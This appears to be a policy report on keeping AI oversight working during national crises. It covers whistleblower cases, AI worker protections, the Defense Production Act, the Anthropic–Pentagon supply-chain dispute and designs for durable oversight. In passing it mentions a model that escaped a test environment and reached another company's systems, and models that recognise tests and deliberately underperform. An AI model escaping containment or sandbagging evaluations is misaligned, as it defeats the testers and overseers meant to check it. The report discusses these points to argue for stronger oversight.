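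The channel failed to protect Drake and probably did not change the NSA's conduct. He has also said that he raised the warrantless surveillance with an NSA lawyer, who told him it was legal. Most of the official recipients knew little or nothing about that surveillance.

#### What the overseers knew

President George W. Bush authorized the NSA's Stellar Wind surveillance program on 4 October 2001. It collected some communications between the United States and other countries without warrants, along with bulk records of Americans' calls and internet traffic. The NSA's inspector general learned of it only in August 2002, and officials later refused to show him the legal opinion that justified it.

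The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally approves wiretaps of this sort. The administration told the court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, about the program in January 2002, and told his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, that May. They could not tell the other judges, who did not learn of it until January 2006. No one asked the court to approve the program in its early years, so the two judges who knew had no case to decide.

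Senior officials inside the program had more effect. In March 2004, Justice Department leaders concluded that part of it lacked a legal basis and prepared to resign, and Bush changed it. Judge Kollar-Kotelly approved the bulk collection of internet records that July. The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, and by early 2007 the administration had put the rest of the program under court orders. The leak to the Times, which came from people who had no legal protection, probably did more to bring that about than any whistleblower complaint.

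### Bunnatine Greenhouse and the Iraq oil contract

Bunnatine Greenhouse was the senior civilian contracting official at the Army Corps of Engineers. Shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Corps planned to give Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), then part of Halliburton, a contract worth up to $7 billion to restore Iraq's oil industry. The Corps did not invite other bids. KBR had written the classified plan for the work, and the Corps argued that no other company could start in time.

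Greenhouse accepted that the emergency might justify a short contract without competition, but not one that could last five years. Her superiors insisted, so she signed and wrote her objection on the document by hand. In June 2005 she told a panel of Senate Democrats that it was the worst contract abuse she had seen in her career. The Corps demoted her that August, citing poor performance. She sued, and in July 2011 the government agreed to pay her $970,000.

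The Corps had replaced the contract with two competitive ones in January 2004, and KBR won the larger. By then auditors and members of Congress were questioning KBR's fuel prices, so Greenhouse can claim only part of the credit for the change. Her disclosures did not protect her from demotion, and compensation came almost six years later. Her handwritten note gave later investigators a dated record of what the Corps had known.

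### Rick Bright and the pandemic

Rick Bright, the director of the emergency medicines agency BARDA, warned in January 2020 that the United States would run short of masks. In March he resisted pressure to make the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine widely available for COVID-19. By his account, he helped limit their authorization to hospital patients. He also gave a reporter emails about the dispute.

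The health department removed Bright from BARDA in April, and he filed a formal complaint on 5 May. Within days the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, found reasonable grounds to believe that the department had retaliated against him. It recommended reinstating him for 45 days while it investigated, but the department did not do so. Bright testified to Congress on 14 May, resigned in October and reached a settlement with the government in August 2021.

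The complaint won Bright compensation but did not get him his job back. It did not clearly change any decision. The FDA withdrew the drugs' authorization in June, but it did so after new trial results. If Bright did persuade officials to restrict the drugs in March, his internal dissent achieved more than his protected disclosure.

Greenhouse and Bright could at least describe their concerns in public hearings, because most of what they knew was unclassified. Of the three, prosecutors charged only Drake, who could not do the same.

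### Who is willing to report

Surveys are a better guide than famous cases to what most workers do. The Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 federal employees in 2010 and compared their answers with those from a 1992 survey. In both years, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced retaliation or threats of it. Employees cared more about whether anyone would act on a report than about their own safety. However, the survey relied on self-reports and excluded the main intelligence agencies.

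People also overestimate how willing they would be to report wrongdoing. In a 2012 experiment, the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange asked 149 Dutch students to recruit friends for a study that had apparently harmed earlier volunteers. The students could report it anonymously to an ethics committee. About 9 percent did so, 14 percent refused to help but did not report it, and 77 percent complied. When the researchers described the same situation to 138 other students, 65 percent predicted that they would report it and only 4 percent that they would comply. Surveys of AI engineers may similarly overestimate how many would speak up.

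*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It recommends anonymous reporting, financial rewards, protection, advice for potential whistleblowers and enough staff to handle reports. Since all 30 subjects became whistleblowers, the cases are better evidence of what whistleblowers needed than of why others kept quiet.

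### Protections for AI workers

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning about AI. One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

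California's SB 53 now protects employees who assess or manage a frontier developer's most serious safety risks. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, which removes much of the law's value for military AI.

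The federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would set a lower threshold by protecting AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and reached another company's systems. It is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who warned the government about such a risk beforehand.

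Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and 22 groups have endorsed it (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). It was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical amendment to the annual defense bill. The Senate then failed, by a vote of 50–46, to bring the defense bill to the floor. In September POGO expected that negotiators might work from the committee's text of the defense bill instead, so the amendment will probably need the negotiators' agreement to survive.

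Since August 2026, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected workers who report breaches of the AI Act. They can report internally or to a public authority, and may go public if the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent. But the directive leaves national security and classified information to the member states, and the AI Act excludes purely military systems. A worker who finds a fault in a model built only for an army must therefore rely on national law.

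### A failed test before delivery

Suppose an engineer at a California company finds that a targeting model failed to respond to an abort command in 3 of 200 simulated missions. The contract allows no such failures. Her manager has marked the test as passed, and the company is due to deliver the model to the Army in ten days.

| Recipient | Before mobilization | After the government classifies the project |
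|---|---|---|
| Company managers | Open, including the anonymous channel | Only managers with clearance and a need to know; an ordinary web form could be a security breach |
| Army contracting officer | Can reject the delivery | Can still reject it, but is under pressure to accept |
| Pentagon inspector general | Open | Open by secure means |
| Congress | Any member or responsible committee | Members and cleared staff, in a secure room |
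| California attorney general | Open if the company broke its own safety framework | Effectively closed, because staff probably lack clearance |
| Press | Risks her job and a lawsuit | Risks prison |

Before mobilization, she should keep a lawful record of the result and tell a senior manager in writing. If that fails, the best person to tell is the contracting officer, who can refuse the model within ten days. The false test record may violate a law related to the contract, so her report would be a protected disclosure. The inspector general can also investigate, but probably not before delivery.

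Now suppose the government has mobilized, classified the project and given the company a priority order under the Defense Production Act. The order does not cancel her protection as a contractor's employee, and she can still resign. But her manager can now blame the government for the deadline, and she can't take the test record home or show it to a lawyer who lacks clearance. She has to find out which secure system the inspector general uses, possibly by asking the security officer who works for her manager.

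If the customer is the NSA, the ordinary contractor law does not cover her, and she cannot sue if the company fires her. A complaint through the urgent-concern procedure could take 21 days to reach Congress even if every official met the deadline, by which time the NSA would have had the model for eleven days.

### The risk of helping an enemy

A disclosure about a military model could do serious damage. The engineer's report would explain which conditions made the model ignore an abort command, and an enemy could try to recreate them. A journalist may not know which details are dangerous. Edward Snowden's disclosures exposed the collection of Americans' phone records, but they also exposed spying on foreign governments that had little to do with Americans' privacy.

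The usual argument is that inspectors general and intelligence committees have access to secrets so that workers can report concerns without going to the press. Giving two more cleared people access would add little to the risk of a leak. The argument supports punishing reckless leaks and, equally, keeping the lawful recipients informed. It is much weaker when the government has kept an inspector general out of the program, or can dismiss him as easily as Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

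Cleared recipients also need some way to use what they learn. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, received a briefing on the warrantless surveillance in July 2003. He could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he could not fully evaluate the program, and kept a sealed copy in the committee's secure rooms.

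## Compulsion of AI companies and the role of the courts

A senator with doubts about a secret program may only be able to write a letter, but the company that supplies the program can refuse to keep supplying it, at least until the government overrides the refusal.

A government can compel an unwilling company to act. A priority order puts the government's work ahead of other customers', and a seizure puts officials in charge of the company's property. The government can also exclude a company, which bans it as a supplier and may stop other suppliers from using its products.

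A compulsory order or a ban can defeat a company's own safety limits. Suppose a developer's contract forbids the army to let its model attack targets without human approval. A compulsory order might make the developer deliver the model without that clause. A ban would leave the clause in place, but the army would buy from a rival that has no such clause, and the rival would have seen that adding one can get a company banned.

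### What the Defense Production Act could require

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic in February 2026. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the legal position depends on what the government demands. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting the company, but his analysis concedes a good deal to the government.

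The government can most easily defend an order requiring a company to supply it with an existing product before serving other customers. Agencies routinely place such orders, including for software. These orders do not change an AI model's safeguards, but they could make other users, perhaps including outside testers, wait longer for access.

A demand to drop contract limits is a much closer legal question. The government would argue that it wants the same model on different terms, and Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The company would answer that it doesn't sell an unrestricted model to anyone, so the government is demanding a new product. Federal rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.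 Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. Presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War, so there are few rulings on it.

The government's argument is weaker if it orders a company to retrain a model without its safeguards. A retrained model looks like a new product, and James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to authorize such orders clearly. The government could reply that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the Defense Production Act. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat a developer's training choices as expression, but it is unsettled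 whether they would.

The government can also compel companies to provide information, and it has used this power for oversight. In October 2023 President Biden used Title VII of the DPA to make developers of the largest models report on their training, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order did not dictate what companies built or when they released it. Republicans called it overreach, reasonably objecting that Congress had not written the DPA as a safety law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could restore the reporting requirement, provided Congress renews the DPA's information power.

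In the grid case, an American company could argue that it does not yet supply the unfinished model, though the argument would be weaker if it had already given partners access. Defying a valid order is a crime, so the company would probably comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. The DPA also shields companies from liability for what they do to comply with an order, so California's attorney general would struggle to penalize the company for skipping its tests.

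### Steel mills, internment and tariffs

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the troops. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorization and weakest when he acts against its will.

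*Youngstown* would help an AI company only if the DPA did not cover the government's demand, because Congress has authorized any valid DPA order. In 1952 the DPA let the president requisition property, a power Truman had not used. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so a president who wanted to seize a developer's model weights would need another law.

In *Korematsu*, the 1944 internment case, the justices accepted the military's account of the danger. Congress had backed the executive by making it a crime to disobey military orders removing people from the West Coast. Jackson dissented, warning that the Court's reasoning would remain "like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. *Korematsu* and the 1952 steel seizure case are consistent with the idea that judges resist a wartime president more readily when Congress has not authorized his actions. But the steel companies also had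 far more influence in 1952 than Japanese Americans had in 1944.

The Court's most recent ruling on emergency economic powers, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, came on 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth's threat. The Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of great economic and political importance. That doctrine would help a company resist forced retraining, but it would help less against a priority order, since Congress openly wrote the DPA to let presidents direct industry.

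### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

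In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", a term similar to the one Hegseth's January memorandum later required in AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

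Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice. It objected to letting a supplier decide where a lawful operation had to stop. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. This is one of the government's stronger points, because a commander could not sensibly depend on reaching a company by phone during an operation.

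#### The ultimatum and the bans

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's term. Otherwise the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defense systems, or use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that Claude was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

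The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran the following day.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under section 3252, a 2010 defense procurement law, and section 4713, a 2018 procurement law that other agencies can also use. Pentagon rules for section 3252 assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the four-page assessment instead, while he was negotiating with the company. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

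### The April refusal

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. The three judges said the case raised difficult questions but did not yet try to answer them. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could not recover, but gave more weight to keeping judges from managing how the military gets vital AI "during an active military conflict". They doubted that the designation had chilled Anthropic's speech, and noted that Amodei had told customers most of them would be unaffected.

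The court therefore gave the war heavy weight before any of its judges had decided whether the designation was lawful. The judges did not want to make the military keep dealing with a supplier it no longer trusted. That concern was reasonable, but the Pentagon itself had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The judges did speed up the case, and heard arguments in May.

### Two courts, opposite answers

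On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit majority | D.C. Circuit dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252: the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Section 4713: the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | Section 4713 |
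| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No. The law covers covert sabotage, not an open dispute over terms | Yes. A supplier's motive does not matter | No. The law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means |
| Evidence of risk | Slim, and partly based on a misunderstanding of the technology | Ample | Did not turn on this |
| Notice | The government had to give notice first, because it had shown no urgency | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough | Did not turn on this |
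| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for public criticism | No violation, because the ban followed the refusal of a contract term | Did not turn on this |

The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about the meaning of a few verbs. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant, so neither required bad intent. Henderson objected that, under this reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce limits the Pentagon thought unreasonable would be certain to manipulate, rather than just pose a risk of doing so. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes both opinions at length, though CCIA is a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case.

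Each side can cite neighboring words in the statute. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest that Congress had enemies in mind, while "extract data" and "any person" suggest something broader. Henderson also relied on the law's history. Frazier (2026) did the same in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, complaining that the majority had preferred a dictionary to Congress's own account of the threat. Henderson's objection is serious because ordinary software licenses also restrict what customers may do. Under the majority's reading, the main limit on the secretary is the requirement that a ban be "necessary to protect national security."

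### Statute, record and deference

The courts disagree partly because of the statutes. A judge could accept that Anthropic is "any person" and still doubt that it is an "adversary". Section 4713 also expressly lets an agency act before giving notice if national security is urgently at stake.

The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the February posts, in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance". She also reviewed Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government's lawyers conceded had no statutory basis. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and retaliation is harder to find in a refusal to buy than in the posts.

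But the courts also read some of the same facts differently. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on occasions when restrictions Anthropic builds into its models had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and she found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or was unhappy with the company's solution.

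In another incident, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The majority thought the resulting dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin stressed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to that use, and that nobody had tried to stop it.

How much each court deferred to the government probably explains much of this difference. Lin accepted that courts should defer to the government on national security, but required some concrete reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its model. The majority left more of that judgment to the Pentagon. Unlike the justices in *Korematsu*, the D.C. Circuit judges could compare the executive's account with another court's detailed findings.

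The government also changed its technical argument. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might poison a future version. Lin treated this change as one sign that the stated reasons were a pretext.

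The majority's concern about built-in restrictions still holds despite that evidence, because a model can refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. This argument is better than Michael's original one. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before deployment and can reject one that refuses too much.

Both laws require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. The government argued that ending its purchases would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not raised that problem and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to handle it. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Hegseth sent committees six identical letters without this explanation, so Congress lost a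 check that did not depend on how a judge viewed Anthropic.

### What remains in force

The section 4713 exclusion still stands, so contractors cannot use Claude on Pentagon work. They can use it for other customers because Lin's judgment removed the broader bans. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the judgment.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably take the case, and counts three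 major cases since 2018 in which that court reversed rulings for the executive.

*Youngstown* was of little help to Anthropic, whose only outright loss in California was on its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products. A president needs authority to take over a steel mill, but agencies can generally choose their suppliers. Companies may therefore have a better constitutional defense against compulsion than against exclusion, even though exclusion can cost them more. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

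The courts also worked at very different speeds. Lin blocked the broad bans after 27 days. The D.C. Circuit ruled more than six months after the designation, after the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed. The June export controls on Anthropic's newer models lasted 18 days, too short for most lawsuits to reach a judgment. Because Hegseth never carried out his DPA threat, no court has decided whether the government can compel a developer to drop its limits.

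### Whether company limits are oversight

Anthropic set the terms on which it sold Claude to the Pentagon, but it was not an oversight body because nobody had given it the task of checking the military. By the five-part test, those terms were a weak check because they rested on a contract that the Pentagon could end. Anthropic also could not see what military users asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the two limits.

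Defenders of the ban add that a company should not have such power. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or restrict critical technology creates a danger even if it intends no sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side. Its argument is easier to appreciate with the politics reversed, since few of Anthropic's supporters would call it a safety check if a supplier whose owner disliked NATO forbade the army to use its model to defend Estonia.

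Anthropic's limit on surveillance raises this problem more than its limit on autonomous warfare does. The autonomous warfare limit rested largely on a claim about the product. A manufacturer can warn an air force not to fly its aircraft above a certain height without taking command of the air force, and military testers can check the warning. The surveillance limit depended more on a view of what the law should allow. Anthropic may have been right that the law was out of date, but its executives had no better claim than Hegseth to settle the matter for the public. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, which it had not done.

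Anthropic's limits made public a dispute over military AI that might otherwise have stayed in contract negotiations, and led two courts to examine the Pentagon's reasons. But they could not stop the Pentagon from using AI in the ways Anthropic opposed, because other developers were willing to supply it. By late February xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

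The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make developers less willing to set such limits. The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude as well as on its contract terms, so a safeguard that makes a model refuse a lawful but dangerous task might also count against its developer. The Pentagon is unlikely to punish every safeguard, because it wants reliable models itself. Still, 38 people who work on AI told the California court that the government's actions threatened to chill professional debate about the technology's risks. A developer that doubts its model is ready for use in a weapon now risks losing its defense business if it insists on a contract that bars that use. It could instead record its doubts in a test report and deliver the model anyway, leaving the government to decide whether to use it in the weapon.

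## Designs for AI oversight that would hold in a crisis

A developer's written doubts about a weapon matter only if someone outside the buying department can read them and demand an answer. Six designs would make that more likely when a government is in a hurry. Each addresses a past failure, but also has a drawback.

### Functions and access written into law

Hegseth could end the Pentagon test office's "non-statutory" work with a memo because Congress had never required that work. CAISI is even more exposed because its whole existence depends on the executive. A law could give CAISI a named task, a right to see models and test results, and a deadline for companies and departments to hand them over. The law should cover any model a department uses, regardless of how the department buys it, because the test office's statute leaves out the fast-track programs.

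Some proposals go partway toward oversight that could hold in a crisis. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft of the act would write CAISI into law, but the commerce secretary would appoint its director. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would let federal evaluators ask companies for internal figures on AI development done without human review.

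The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to one proposed federal framework because its main requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. If Congress wrote today's tests into law, testers might still be running them in ten years. Congress could mostly avoid this by writing the duty to test and the access testers need into law, and letting the office choose the tests. But correcting a badly written duty would still take another act of Congress.

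Legislators can also design statutes to work when officials do nothing. Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker could sue in federal court if the Labor Department had not decided her retaliation complaint within 180 days. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* gives this as an example of a law that would keep working, though more slowly, under an uncooperative executive. The essay acknowledges that a hostile department could rush out a poor decision just before the deadline.

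### Clearances issued before the crisis

A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, so an evaluator who applies on the first day of an emergency may not get it until after the important decisions have been made. *When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026) proposed independent technical bodies with clearances that could check whether contractual safeguards work in classified deployments.

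Legislators need similar help. Senator Rockefeller could not consult even his own staff about warrantless surveillance. Asterisk suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to provide its own technical advisers and stopped funding in 1995. Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, because the president's allies have less reason to ask awkward questions.

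Oversight that relies on evaluators with security clearances is vulnerable because the executive grants clearances and can revoke them, as it did to 37 current and former officials in August 2025. Clearing 30 evaluators for work that needs six would make it harder to stop the work quietly, but a president could still revoke all 30 clearances. Cleared evaluators also give up some freedom to speak, because the government reviews what they publish. Some evaluators should therefore stay uncleared and keep testing public models.

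### Records that outlast the emergency

The law could require a department and its supplier to keep the records an AI auditor would need, including the exact model version and a signed decision accepting the risk. An auditor with a security clearance could read them immediately, and the public could read them after, say, five years unless a judge approved a delay. The Atomic Energy Commission hid the plutonium injections because it feared lawsuits, and a fixed release date would have made that harder.

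An archive of powerful models, and of the tricks that defeat their safeguards, would attract thieves. Instead of holding the model, the auditor can keep a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model's files that would come out different if anyone altered them. When the company later produces its stored copy, she computes the hash again and checks that it matches. A hash cannot restore a deleted file, so deletion would need its own penalty.

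Officials who expect their memos to become public may write fewer of them. To prevent this, the law could require a signed decision before anyone uses the model.

### Protected money and quorum

Congress can fund an AI oversight body for several years at a time, require a minimum number of staff, and let someone other than the president choose temporary replacements for its leaders. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee survived the loss of its chairman in 2020 partly because someone other than the president could choose his replacement.

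Quorum rules need more care, as the privacy board's case showed. If the quorum were a majority of the members still in office, the board could keep working until every member had been removed, but a single remaining member could then act for the whole board. A compromise would let existing investigations continue however many members remain, but require two members to open a new one.

The June draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) put CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million, while other accounts put it at $10 million. An authorization only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. But guaranteed funding would make a bad office as hard for Congress to defund as a good one.

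### Overlapping bodies

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the EU and Britain have their own AI offices. An official who wanted to silence every overseer would therefore have to act in several jurisdictions.

Having several oversight bodies helps less if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three bodies has a 70 percent chance of losing access during a crisis. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three lose access is about 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If a single classification order would shut them all out, the chance is 70 percent. For a classified model, a fourth state agency would therefore add little, but a cleared auditor working for Congress could add a lot.

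Foreign institutions help most when a government needs something from abroad, as Ukraine did when it restored its anti-corruption agencies. Overlapping oversight also means more paperwork, since a developer might have to report a single accident to California, New York and the EU on different deadlines. The EU's code of practice allows two days if the accident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. A shared form would remove much of the duplication. Asterisk also accepts that dispersed authority can slow down an administration with good policies.

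### Procedures agreed beforehand

Officials improvised the June export controls because they had no settled process for stopping a release. A playbook could set out in advance who decides, which short test comes first, who receives the results and how a company appeals.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to a government clearinghouse and then to a working group for that type of threat. The group would already have agreed on first steps, such as cutting the model off from networks. Some controls would tighten automatically when a test result crossed a threshold declared in advance.

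Automatic triggers give companies a reason to game the tests, and some models can recognize a test and deliberately underperform. A plan may also suit past crises better than future ones. Mehta notes that in the United States neither CAISI nor the bureau that runs export controls has authority to require AI incident reports, so the scheme would have to begin as a voluntary pilot.

#### China's emergency planning

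China already treats AI accidents as a kind of disaster. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Guidelines for generative AI services followed that September. They sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work into four phases:

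- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction.

Before releasing a public model that could influence opinion, providers must also register it and pass a security assessment. But Zhang and colleagues consider emergency preparedness underdeveloped, because the current rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems. They recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safeguards for each level of dangerous capability.

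These plans might produce a faster and better organized response than American improvisation would. They do much less to check the government, because the regulators and the official standards committee answer to the same party leadership that would run the emergency response.

#### Crisis exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials or executives and respond to an invented crisis as the organizers add new events. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour tabletop exercise in June 2024 in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry responded to a simulated security incident involving an AI system. After a second exercise that September, CISA published a playbook in January 2025 for sharing information about such incidents, though companies' participation is voluntary.

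*Intelligence Rising* is a game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. Its organizers described 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They found that races between teams were destabilizing, and that teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. These findings come from facilitators' observations rather than a controlled experiment.

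Neither project was designed to test whether an outside evaluator would keep access. An exercise could test this by giving two groups the same crisis but only one of them a security-cleared evaluator, then comparing how quickly each group acted and how many planted faults it caught. Officials might still not act on the results. In 2019, American health officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion and found that agencies were unsure who was in charge. The same confusion appeared when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

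### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already contains an emergency procedure, Article 46, which lets a country allow a high-risk AI system into use before its conformity assessment is finished. The provider must normally complete this assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market or into use. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of electricity.

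The national market surveillance authority, which polices products under the Act, may authorize a specific system on its own territory after a justified request. It may do so only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorization lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, but the Act sets no maximum number of days. The authority can grant it only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements.

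Police and civil protection authorities may use an AI system without prior authorization in an urgent case involving public security or an imminent threat to life. They must request authorization without undue delay, during or after the use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must immediately stop using the system and discard all its results and outputs.

The national authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states about each authorization, but may leave out sensitive police data. They have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the authorization unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

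In the grid case, a civil protection agency in an EU country could start using the AI system on Friday and request authorization afterward, while a private grid operator would need authorization first. A defense ministry might claim the Act's military exemption, but restoring electricity to civilians is hard to describe as an exclusively military purpose.

Article 46 combines speed with a decision by someone other than the user, and a refusal has consequences. It also has some defects:

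- For most high-risk systems the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the procedure that Article 46 postpones may involve no independent evaluator.
- Discarding outputs works for a mistaken face-recognition match but cannot undo a command that cut off a hospital's power. Read literally, the rule might also destroy evidence that an auditor needs.
- General-purpose models need no conformity assessment before release, so Article 46 has no bearing on decisions like the ones about Fable 5.

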